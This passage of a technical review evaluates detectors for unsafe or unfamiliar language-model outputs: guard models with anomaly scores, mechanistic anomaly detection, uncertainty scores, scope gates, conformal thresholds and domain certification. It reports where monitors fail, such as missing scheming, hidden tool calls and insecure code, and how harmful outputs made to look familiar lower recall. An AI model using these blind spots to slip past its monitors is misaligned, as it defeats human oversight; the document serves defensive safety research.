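| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant lavishly praises a user for skipping a check on spark plugs | 2,203 |
| Controlling | The assistant urges a shopper without a receipt to make a scene | 1,499 |

The prompts in the first four sets are unlike those in training, while the last three sets pair ordinary prompts with strange responses.

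To check that the failures were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for them in samples of the training data. The model found most types of failure in less than 3% of the guard's training conversations, but it found controlling responses in 7.8%. The researchers attributed most of the matches to the model's mistakes. If some were real, they could help explain why the guard did best on controlling responses.

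The guard is a language model with a classification layer on top. For the anomaly score, the researchers took the guard's final-layer activations at the last token, fitted one Gaussian to the safe training conversations, and computed the Mahalanobis distance of each new conversation. They added this to the guard's score:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

The weight λ is necessary because typical distances run from 50 to 100, while the guard's scores are much smaller. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 6. A familiar safe conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 2 and passes. A deceptive one with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 90 gets 7, so the system flags it even though the guard score was on the safe side. With a more confident guard score of −6, the total would be 3 and the deceptive conversation would pass, because a weighted sum lets a confident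 mistake cancel out a large distance.

Feng and colleagues used the largest λ that did not reduce recall on *familiar* unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate, which avoids tuning the weight on the held-out failures. However, they may have used those failures to choose the activations. They compared six options, taking activations from either the guard or the original pretrained model and combining tokens in three ways, and the published comparison uses recall on the held-out failures. Five options averaged between 39.3% and 40.6%, and the one they adopted averaged 44.8%.

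### What the anomaly scores added

The table gives recall in percent for the guard built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The perplexity score comes from a separate language model trained on safe conversations and is higher when that model predicts the text poorly.

| Test set | Guard | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
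| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
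| Average of the seven held-out sets | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which are not a held-out failure. Without them, the guard alone missed 68.7% of the held-out failures on average, and adding Mahalanobis distance reduced this to 61.9%, recovering about a tenth of what the guard missed. Mahalanobis distance raised the average for all six guards the researchers trained, by 2.6 to 7.6 points.

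The gain was largest on jailbreaks, where recall rose by 18 points. On insecure code, where the guard missed every example, the distance caught fewer than 2 in 100. Some of the jailbreak gain may reflect strange prompts more than harmful responses. In the published jailbreak example, the user asks in code how to sabotage an aircraft's navigation system, and the assistant replies with a general account of how such systems work.

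The size of the average gain is also uncertain. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* lists 46.7% for the guard with Mahalanobis distance, which differs from the paper's average mainly because the leaderboard gives 17.4% for missing tools where the paper gives 2.7%. A table in the paper's appendix gives 43.1% for the same combination. In that table, the gain also depends on the threshold. Mahalanobis distance raised average recall only from 33.7% to 34.9% at a 0.5% false positive rate, but from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%. The test set has 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so the 0.5% threshold depends on the 11 or so with the highest scores.

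Training several guards and looking for disagreement did not improve recall. Feng and colleagues trained five guards and used the highest score, which gave an average recall of 37.1%, slightly below a single guard's. The guards' scores were highly correlated, so they tended to miss the same conversations.

### Why most of the tool and code failures passed

To see what the Mahalanobis detector was measuring, the researchers applied PCA to the activations of their largest Qwen guard (32 billion parameters). Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling responses also fell along this line, while the tool and code failures lay farther from it.

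Adding the detector to this guard raised recall by 22 percentage points on jailbreaks and 19 on scheming, but by only 3 on insecure code and missing tools and by 0.4 on hidden tool calls. Feng and colleagues conclude that the detector helps most with failures far from the line. That is true of the relative increase in recall, which is infinite for insecure code because the guard alone caught none, but in percentage points the pattern is closer to the reverse. Distance from the line was visible on the plot but rarely enough to push a conversation over the threshold.

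One likely reason is that the guard's activations keep mainly the information used for its own task. The researchers suggest that a guard may lose distinctions that didn't matter in training, so its activations for new failures resemble those for familiar outputs. An anomaly detector built on these activations would then miss some of the same failures as the guard. Another possibility is that the distances were large but the guard's confident "safe" scores outweighed them. The published results give only combined scores for this detector, which aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

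Perplexity has a different weakness because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose a safe conversation of 200 tokens has an average surprise (−log p) of 2 nats per token. If flattery raises 100 of the tokens to 4 nats, the average becomes 3. If a false claim about a tool raises only 10 tokens, even to 8 nats each, the average becomes only 2.3, which could easily be within the normal range. This fits the results, in which perplexity added 9 points on sycophancy, where much of the response is unusual, and reduced recall on both kinds of tool deception.

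### A larger guard or more varied training data

Instead of adding anomaly scores, a developer could improve the guard itself. Feng and colleagues report that a small guard with anomaly scores outperformed a guard about 20 times larger without them. This holds for the Qwen models by a small margin. The 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both anomaly scores has an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. The smaller guard needs both scores to outperform the larger one, since its recall is 34.1% with Mahalanobis distance alone. Computing the other score, perplexity, requires running a second language model.

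The claim fails for Gemma. The 2-billion-parameter guard with both scores reached 34.8% recall, compared with 40.4% for the 27-billion-parameter guard without them. Adding both scores to the larger guard raised its recall by only 0.4 points, and the researchers suspect that they trained it with unsuitable settings.

Training a guard on more varied failures gave higher average recall than adding anomaly scores. For each of seven failure types, Feng and colleagues trained a guard on the original data plus the other six types. With Gemma 2 9B, these guards caught an average of 51.8% of failures of the type left out, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both anomaly scores. More varied data also gave the higher average for the other five models. Some of the types resemble each other, especially the two kinds of tool deception, which makes the test easier. But recall on scheming rose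 from 37.1% to 81.6%, even though no other type involves private reasoning about a hidden goal. Recall on insecure code remained very low, at 1.9%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training data doesn't reliably help. They compared each guard trained on varied data with the union of six guards that each learned one additional type of failure, counting a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single guard did much better on scheming and hidden tool calls but about the same or worse on most other types. However, each of the six guards could flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so the union could flag up to 6%, while the single guard could flag only 1%. The comparison therefore probably understates the benefit of variety. They did not test anomaly scores on top of a guard with varied training, the combination a developer would most want to know about.

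### The cost in harmless conversations

All of these false positive rates refer to familiar conversations. The test with 500 harmless conversations in Swahili shows what happened with unfamiliar ones.

| Method (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall | Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
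| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The second row adds the score from an instruction-following model that the researchers prompted to rate its confidence about each conversation. Perplexity gave most of the gain in recall with about a ninth of the false alarms that Mahalanobis distance caused. The Mahalanobis system flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation but missed more than 90% of the conversations in which an assistant secretly misused a tool. Changing the language evidently moved the guard's activations much farther than deception did.

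Adding 20 examples can repair a Gaussian fitted to tens of thousands because the new examples stretch the covariance in their own direction. If m of n reference examples lie at the same point, the squared Mahalanobis distance of that point can't exceed n/m − 1, however remote it is. With 40,000 safe conversations and 20 identical additions, the limit is 2,000, or a distance of about 45, which is below the range of 50 to 100 that Feng and colleagues call typical. Real Swahili conversations differ from one another, so the limit applies to them only roughly.

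The test included no harmful conversations in Swahili. The guard's false positive rate of zero could mean that it can distinguish harmful from harmless Swahili or that it flags nothing in Swahili, and after the repair the detector might pass harmful Swahili as well. Recall stayed at 44.8%, but it was measured on the original test sets, so it doesn't show whether harmful Swahili would be caught.

### Distance from safe data alone

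MOOD does not test the proposal to escalate outputs that resemble neither reference set. Its Gaussian is fitted only to safe conversations, so a familiar kind of unsafe conversation and a new kind can be equally far from it. The guard has learned from both safe and unsafe examples, but its score shows only which class a conversation fits better, not how far it is from the unsafe examples.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run because the training set includes labelled unsafe conversations. A developer could fit a second Gaussian to them, set a separate threshold for each Gaussian, and count how many of the guard's mistakes fall outside both regions. Separate thresholds would also prevent a confident guard score from cancelling out a large distance. The natural candidates are conversations far from the line between safe and unsafe on the PCA plot, including the tool and code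 failures that the guard nearly always missed. It is unknown whether these are far enough out in the full activation space to fall outside both regions.

### Unusual reasons for ordinary answers

A guard classifies only the text of a conversation, and sometimes nothing in the text is wrong. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Paul Christiano described in 2022, looks instead for unusual activity inside the model that wrote the answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) on models they had trained to behave in two ways. The models answered as well as they could when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and used a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

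The detectors were trained only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested on picking out the Bob cases among hard questions with names not seen in training. The tasks ranged from arithmetic to judging a text's sentiment, and the table gives AUROCs for some of them. Each "best" column reports the result for the best detector and layer, chosen after the fact, so its figures are optimistic.

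| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

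The detectors did very well on arithmetic with both models, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of the low scores don't reflect detector failures, because Llama never learned the faulty behaviour for hemispheres or science questions, which left little to detect. Llama did learn it for populations and sentiment, yet the average detector did no better than chance. Sentiment is the clearest failure, because the population result has another possible explanation. The correct answers in the population data shifted from nearly all "true" in training to nearly all "false" in the test, which may have impaired the detectors, though the same data caused no such trouble with Mistral.

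Using several detectors together would not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, the results of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with those of a method based on sparse autoencoders. Scores that measured how much each part of the model affected its answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the activation scores brought no improvement. Access to the unlabelled test data did help, and on Mistral a method that used it averaged 0.936, compared with 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance. However, Bob cases were common in that data, and real anomalies might not be.

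The detectors were also probably not responding to the faulty reasoning. An earlier version of the data used only one name for each character, and switching to many names made detection worse or no better on every task but one, which suggests that the detectors were partly recognising the names. On modular addition, Mistral never learned to behave differently for Bob, yet the detectors' average AUROC was 0.878.

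Johnston and colleagues also scored the questions where Bob's rule happens to give the right answer separately from those where it gives a wrong one. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 when the two characters agreed and 0.790 when they didn't, so the detector was slightly worse at finding Bob when his answer was wrong.

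## Whether unfamiliar answers are the wrong ones

Many developers also want their systems to abstain on answers that are false or badly written, even when the model is behaving normally and the answers are harmless.

If someone asks the household assistant how to wash a wool jumper, the answers "at 30 degrees" and "at 90 degrees" have nearly the same embedding and both look like ordinary laundry advice, but the second would ruin the jumper. An answer about getting squid ink out of a velvet stage curtain may be far from every reference example and still be right. The language model's training data is also much larger than any reference set, so it may cover subjects that the reference set doesn't.

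### Subtracting a background

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, used embedding distance to decide which summaries and translations to withhold. They trained their summarisation model on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries, and their translation model on paired English and French sentences. They averaged each model's final-layer hidden states over the source text to get an input embedding, and over the generated text to get an output embedding.

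They fitted one Gaussian to the training inputs and another to the reference outputs. Plain Mahalanobis distance to these Gaussians worked unevenly, so they subtracted the distance to a second, *background* Gaussian fitted to general web text:

RMD(x) = D²(x) − D₀²(x)

The *relative Mahalanobis distance* is D² − D₀², where D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the training Gaussian and D₀² is the squared distance to the background Gaussian. If two articles both have a D² of 1,100, but D₀² is 1,300 for the first and 950 for the second, their relative distances are −200 and 150. Only the second looks more like general web text than like a BBC article. Apart from an additive constant, half the relative distance is the logarithm of the ratio of an article's likelihood under the background Gaussian to its likelihood under the training Gaussian.

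For outputs, the background consists of what the model writes when given web text. This needs no reference summaries and gives the detector examples of the model's output on unfamiliar input.

The subtraction helped more with input embeddings than with output embeddings. When separating CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, it raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 on inputs, but only from 0.944 to 0.958 on outputs. The model's perplexity on its own summaries had an AUROC of 0.424, below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means the model was usually more confident on the unfamiliar articles. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that was probably easy to predict.

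### Choosing which summaries to withhold

Flagging a CNN article as unfamiliar is useful only if the model's summary of it is likely to be bad. Ren and colleagues had crowdworkers rate summaries from four datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives Kendall's τ between each score and these ratings. This is the share of summary pairs that the score ranks in the same order as the ratings, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. The entailment score comes from a separate model that predicts whether the article supports the summary.

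| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Entailment score | 0.337 | 0.381 |
| Relative distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and relative distance | 0.250 | 0.415 |

On BBC articles, distance barely predicted quality. It probably correlates strongly with quality on the pooled data because it separates the datasets. Suppose half of the summaries come from a familiar source and half from an unfamiliar one, so that about half of all pairs contain one of each. If the familiar summary is better in 90% of these mixed pairs, a score that always ranks the familiar summary higher and orders same-source pairs at random has a τ of 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4.

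Perplexity has the opposite weakness, since its correlation with the ratings fell to 0.068 on SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues unlike anything in the training data. The combined score in the table adds the two percentile ranks, so an output that ranks high on either measure is a candidate for withholding. (The optimal rule for combining error risk with unfamiliarity also adds two terms, but it weights them by how serious each kind of mistake is.) Ren and colleagues call this procedure *selective generation*. Withholding outputs by the combined scores gave the best average quality at almost every abstention rate, and it removed outputs for the chat dialogues and Reddit stories first.

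Distance worked less well on translation. On a mixture of all the translation datasets, the relative distance of the input had a τ of 0.195 with an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.286 for perplexity and 0.361 for the two combined. Distance alone beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of the translations.

The legal texts in that test were an exception. Ren and colleagues had labelled them out-of-distribution, but they scored as *more* typical than the held-out test data by relative distance (AUROC 0.389). Many of their words appeared in the training set, and the model translated them well, so the score correctly indicated translation quality even though it failed to detect a new dataset.

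### Density scores on question answering

Later work on larger models found these distances much less useful. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared them with two other families of scores. Probability-based scores use the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Sampling-based scores measure how much the model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question several times. *Semantic entropy*, for example, groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

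The benchmark's main measure is the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR), which tracks how the average quality of the remaining answers changes as the system withholds the most suspect ones. It equals 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. Suppose two of four answers are wrong. With a perfect ordering, the system withholds the wrong answers first, so accuracy is 50%, 67%, 100% and 100% after it withholds none, one, two and three answers. If it instead withholds a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one, accuracy is 50%, 67%, 50% and 100%. This ordering's gains over a constant 50% total 67 points, compared with 117 for the perfect ordering, so its PRR is about 0.57.

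The table gives PRRs for Mistral 7B. CoQA and TriviaQA questions have short answers, MMLU is multiple choice, and GSM8k contains school mathematics problems with worked solutions.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Perplexity | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
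| Mahalanobis distance | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| Hybrid of distance and probability | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Both distances were useless or slightly misleading on every task except GSM8k, and subtracting a background made almost no difference. Stable LM 2 12B showed the same pattern. On the first three tasks, the hybrid matched perplexity to within 0.01 for both models. Distance seems to have contributed only on GSM8k, where the hybrid beat perplexity by 0.17 with Mistral and 0.07 with Stable LM. A worked solution runs to more than a hundred tokens, so a wrong one has more chances to look unusual than a wrong one-word answer.

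Answer length also affects the other families. Across all tasks and both models, the PRR of the answer's probability fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those longer than 210. One of the best sampling methods scored 0.63 or 0.64 at both extremes. Mahalanobis distance scored no higher than 0.12 in any length group.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports more favorable results. Methods from OOD research, applied to wrong answers on reasoning tasks, consistently beat a range of baselines. This fits the result on GSM8k. But the methods' scores typically reflect how certain the model is, so their success is not necessarily evidence that distance from a reference set helps detect wrong answers.

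A detector could also check whether an answer is unusual for its question rather than unusual in general. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a small model to predict the distribution of likely answers' meanings from the prompt alone. The density of the actual answer under that distribution detected hallucinations with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The entropy of the distribution did better, and it can be computed before the answering model writes anything. The paper doesn't recommend the density as a predictor on its own.

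### When distance helps

The LM-Polygraph results agree with the BBC column of the earlier table and don't refute Ren and colleagues. Vashurin and colleagues fitted the distances to 1,000 training examples from the same dataset they tested on, so hardly any test question was unfamiliar.

Suppose 900 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are familiar, and 10% of those are wrong. If 60% of the 100 unfamiliar answers are wrong, withholding them all removes 60 of the 150 errors, along with 40 correct answers, and the error rate falls from 15% to 10%. If only 10% of the unfamiliar answers are wrong, withholding them removes 10 errors and 90 correct answers, and the error rate stays at 10%. Distance is therefore worth using when some inputs are of a kind the model handles much less accurately, as when the BBC summariser is given chat dialogues.

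This rule cannot get the error rate below 10% in either case, because the remaining errors are all in familiar answers. Finding those errors requires a score that can rank familiar answers, such as the answer's probability or the agreement between samples.

### Distances for each token

Averaging a whole answer into one embedding may hide the word that makes it wrong. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) computed the Mahalanobis distance of each token in each layer, then averaged the distances. On 11 datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, distances computed on whole-answer embeddings were again close to random except on GSM8k. The token version did better on all but one dataset.

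Vazhentsev and colleagues also changed the reference set, fitting the Gaussians only to tokens from answers that had passed a correctness check. On two datasets, this raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 compared with using all answers. The detector then measures distance from *correct* answers, so it needs correctness labels before any further training.

PCA then reduces the distances from all layers to ten numbers, and a linear regression uses them to predict answer quality. In the final version, the regression also uses the probability of the whole answer. The table shows PRRs for Llama, using the relative form of the distance. SAPLMA, in the third column, is a classifier that is trained on labelled hidden states and doesn't compute distances.

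| Dataset | Probability | Sampling (SAR) | Classifier | Distances and regression | With probability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.465 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.192 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.284 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

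The regression explains only part of the improvement. It usually did about as well as the best single layer, so it mainly saves the developer from having to find that layer. The use of labels in general explains more of the improvement. On GSM8k and MMLU, the classifier came within 0.03 of the regression on distances, although it fell well behind on CoQA and TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, nearly all of the final version's success comes from the probability, which scores 0.687 by itself.

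The regression also does worse on unfamiliar data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, the PRR of the final version fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA and from 0.575 to 0.304 on MedQUAD. Both results were lower than the PRR of the answer's probability. A hybrid that combines the ranks of the two scores did better. It beat probability by a lot on MMLU (0.770 against 0.405) and by less on a set of science questions, but was within 0.01 of it on TruthfulQA and MedQUAD.

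The best argument for these methods is their speed. They added 5% to 8% to the time needed to produce an answer, while the leading sampling methods added 315% to 700%. A developer with a few hundred checked answers from the same task has good reason to try token distances on long answers, where probability is a weak signal and sampling is slow.

### Questions outside the knowledge base

Some assistants look up passages in a fixed knowledge base and pass them to a language model, a design called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A question is out of scope for such an assistant if the knowledge base can't help answer it. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) built gates to detect these questions in 16 domains. They applied PCA to the embeddings of the knowledge base, projected each question onto the selected components, and used the projection to classify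 the question as in or out of scope.

The PCA step uses only the knowledge base, but the classifiers, including a Gaussian mixture and an SVM, learned from labelled in-scope and out-of-scope questions. A plain Mahalanobis detector fitted to in-scope questions did about as well on three of the four datasets, with accuracies of 92% to 99%. On questions about substance use, it reached only 80%, while the best SVM reached 98%. These tests were fairly easy because the out-of-scope questions were on topics from other domains.

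A harder test used 201 messages that users of the forum 4chan had sent to a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines. Three methods had exactly the same accuracy, 76.6%, probably because each rejected every message and 154 of the 201 were out of scope.

The researchers then asked whether out-of-scope questions lead to bad answers. In two of the domains, they let the system answer every question and had people rate the answers from 1 to 5.

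| Domain and rating | In scope | Out of scope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, relevance | 4.71 | 4.37 | 0.00004 |
| COVID-19, correctness | 4.43 | 4.38 | 0.571 |
| Substance use, relevance | 3.03 | 2.31 | 0.001 |
| Substance use, correctness | 4.33 | 4.09 | 0.064 |

Answers to out-of-scope questions were clearly less relevant, but not significantly less correct. The 0.24-point drop in correctness for substance use could still be real. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers, can draw on a great deal of information outside both knowledge bases, so their answers can be true without addressing the question.

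When used to filter the 300 COVID-19 questions, the Gaussian mixture accepted 134 of the 150 in-scope questions but rejected only 48 of the 150 out-of-scope questions. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same, accepted 126 and rejected 89. Overall accuracy was 61% for the mixture and 72% for GPT-4o, though Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call the two comparable. The mixture is faster, taking about 26 microseconds per question once the embedding exists, compared with about three seconds for GPT-4o.

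Answers to the 48 questions that the mixture stopped were rated less relevant than answers to the 102 it missed (4.04 and 4.54 on average), but almost equally correct (4.30 and 4.34). This kind of gate suits an assistant that should stay within its sources. It can't decide whether a question should be allowed, because a question about hiding drug use could fall well within the scope of a substance-use knowledge base. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues therefore leave that decision to a separate policy filter.

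## Thresholds, guarantees and the load on human reviewers

Scope gates, guard models and anomaly detectors all produce scores, and a developer has to set the threshold at which an output goes to a reviewer. Statistical methods can guarantee a limit on false alarms, but only while new outputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

### A threshold from held-out safe outputs

Suppose a developer fits a detector and keeps back n safe outputs that played no part in the fit. If high scores are suspect, the *conformal p-value* of a new output x is

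p(x) = (1 + number of held-out outputs that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

The system flags x when p(x) is at most α. The conformal p-value p(x) is the tail share described earlier, except that it also counts the new output, so it can never be zero. If 3 of 1,000 held-out outputs score at least as high as x, p(x) is 4/1,001, or about 0.004.

The guarantee assumes that a safe new output is *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank, so the p-value is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The probability that the p-value is at most α is therefore no more than α. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the guarantee still holds.

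*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that these p-values work with any detector, however complex, and any distribution of outputs. With 1,000 held-out outputs and α = 0.01, the system flags any output that scores above the tenth-highest held-out output. With fewer than 99 held-out outputs, the system flags nothing, because the smallest possible p-value is above 0.01.

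The 1% limit applies to the average false positive rate over all the held-out sets a developer might have drawn, but a developer normally has only one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual false positive rate for a single set. With 1,000 held-out outputs, there is about a 7% chance that the rate exceeds 1.5%, and with 1,600 the chance is still about 3%. In those cases, the developer would get over 50% more false alarms than planned until the set was replaced.

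They also derive a correction that holds for at least 90% of held-out sets, at every threshold at once. With 1,000 held-out outputs, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. An output must then score above the fourth-highest held-out output, instead of the tenth-highest, to be flagged at 1%. This also lowers recall.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover missed harms

The argument uses only safe outputs, so it doesn't show how unsafe ones score. A detector that scored outputs at random would satisfy the guarantee, but it would flag only 1% of unsafe outputs, the same rate as for safe ones. The bleach answer could have a p-value of 0.9. An attacker who makes harmful outputs look familiar can lower recall without affecting the false positive rate.

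For a detector fitted to unsafe examples, applying the same formula to held-out *unsafe* outputs would limit how often the detector rejects an unsafe output. But this limit applies only to future unsafe outputs exchangeable with the labelled ones, so it does not cover new kinds of harm.

Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, use unsafe examples to improve detection while keeping the guarantee for safe outputs. Their method fits one detector to each class and computes a p-value from each. A small u₀ means that the output fits the safe set badly, and a small u₁ means that it fits the unsafe set badly. The method then takes the ratio

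r(x) = u₀(x) / u₁(x)

An output with u₀ = 0.02 and u₁ = 0.5 has a ratio of 0.04, which suggests harm. With the same u₀ but u₁ = 0.02, the ratio is 1. The ratio is not itself a valid p-value, so the method also computes it for every held-out safe output and finds where the new ratio ranks among them:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out safe outputs with a ratio of at most r(x)) / (n + 1)

The calculation treats the new output the same way as the held-out safe ones, so the symmetry argument still applies. The argument requires no assumption about the unsafe examples, so unrepresentative ones can reduce recall but can't raise the false positive rate above α.

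The labelled examples can also help the developer choose between detectors, or reverse a score that ranks unsafe outputs as more normal than safe ones. Liang and colleagues warn against trying several detectors and keeping whichever flags the most outputs, because this greatly increases false alarms. Their selection rule avoids this by treating the new output and the held-out safe ones in the same way.

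The ratio is less suitable for finding outputs outside both sets. An output very far from both gets the smallest possible p-value for each, so its ratio depends only on the sizes of the held-out sets. With 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe held-out outputs, the ratio is about 0.1, and with 1,000 of each it is 1. The same output could therefore be suspect in one case but not the other. A developer who wants to escalate such outputs should keep the two p-values separate.

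### Certifying that a model stays on topic

*Domain certification* provides a guarantee about outputs the developer doesn't want. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with a method called VALID. VALID compares the deployed language model L with a much smaller *guide model* G trained only on text about the permitted subject.

For a prompt x, the deployed model writes a response y of N tokens. VALID accepts the response if

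log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then abstains. The threshold grows with N because the log ratio adds up over tokens. Whenever VALID accepts a response, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) G(y), so one attempt returns that response with at most this probability. Over T attempts, the probability is at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The guide never sees the prompt, so the bound holds for every prompt, including any jailbreak.

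Suppose k = 2, which means the deployed model can give each token, on average, at most four times the guide's probability. If the deployed model gives each token a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives 0.05 to on-topic tokens and 0.01 to off-topic ones, the ratios are 2 and 10, so VALID accepts the on-topic response and rejects the off-topic one. If the off-topic response has ten tokens and T = 1, no prompt can produce it with a probability above (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

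This limits the probability of each particular off-topic response, but not the total probability of going off topic. There may be so many possible off-topic responses that their limits add up to more than one. Emde and colleagues instead report the largest limit, ε, over a test set of off-topic responses. They suggest that a service with 10 requests per second needs an ε of about 10⁻⁹ to keep responses from such a set to one a year. That is right for a single response, but the guaranteed limit for a set of 1,000 would be 1,000 times weaker.

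In tests on medical questions, VALID had to reject 15% of valid medical responses to reach ε = 10⁻⁵. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, found that with off-topic responses from real chatbot conversations, VALID rejected more than half of the valid responses before it gave any meaningful limit. Their alternative, PRISM, starts from a pretrained guide and trains it on both medical and off-topic responses.

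The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. An answer counts only if it is correct and the method accepts the matching full-length response.

| Method | No certificate | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, tested by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, guide trained as a language model (best version) | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
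| PRISM, guide trained as a classifier | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two sets of results for VALID may differ because ε depends on the worst response in the off-topic test set. Short responses are especially hard to certify against, and chat logs probably contain many of them. A certificate therefore means little without a description of that test set.

PRISM's classifier version rejected 0.1% of valid medical responses from the dataset, but 8.6% of those written by the deployed model. Zhang and colleagues had set the threshold on responses from the datasets. Developers should set thresholds on outputs from the model they plan to monitor, for the same reason that conformal p-values require exchangeable data.

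An on-topic answer can also be unsafe or wrong. On false but convincing medical answers, VALID had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80, and the best version of PRISM had an AUROC of 0.92. Neither guide takes the question as input, so "Yes, equal parts is fine" gets the same guide score whether the user asked about oil or bleach.

### One million outputs a day

Suppose a service produces one million outputs a day, 100 of them unsafe. The detector flags 1% of safe outputs and has a recall of 45%, about the average that Feng and colleagues measured for a guard with Mahalanobis distance. It then flags 9,999 safe outputs and 45 unsafe ones, and misses the other 55 unsafe outputs. About one in 223 flagged outputs is unsafe. At a minute each, reviewers need 167 hours to check all 10,044, or a full day's work for 21 people.

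At the example costs used earlier, review makes sense above a 1% chance of harm, so this queue would not be worth reading, because only 0.45% of it is harmful. A stricter threshold would make reviews more productive. The recall figures Feng and colleagues reported at other false positive rates imply that the first 5,000 false alarms would come with about 35 unsafe outputs, the next 5,000 with 8 more, and the next 10,000 with 13 more. Reviewers who can't read the whole queue should therefore start with the highest scores.

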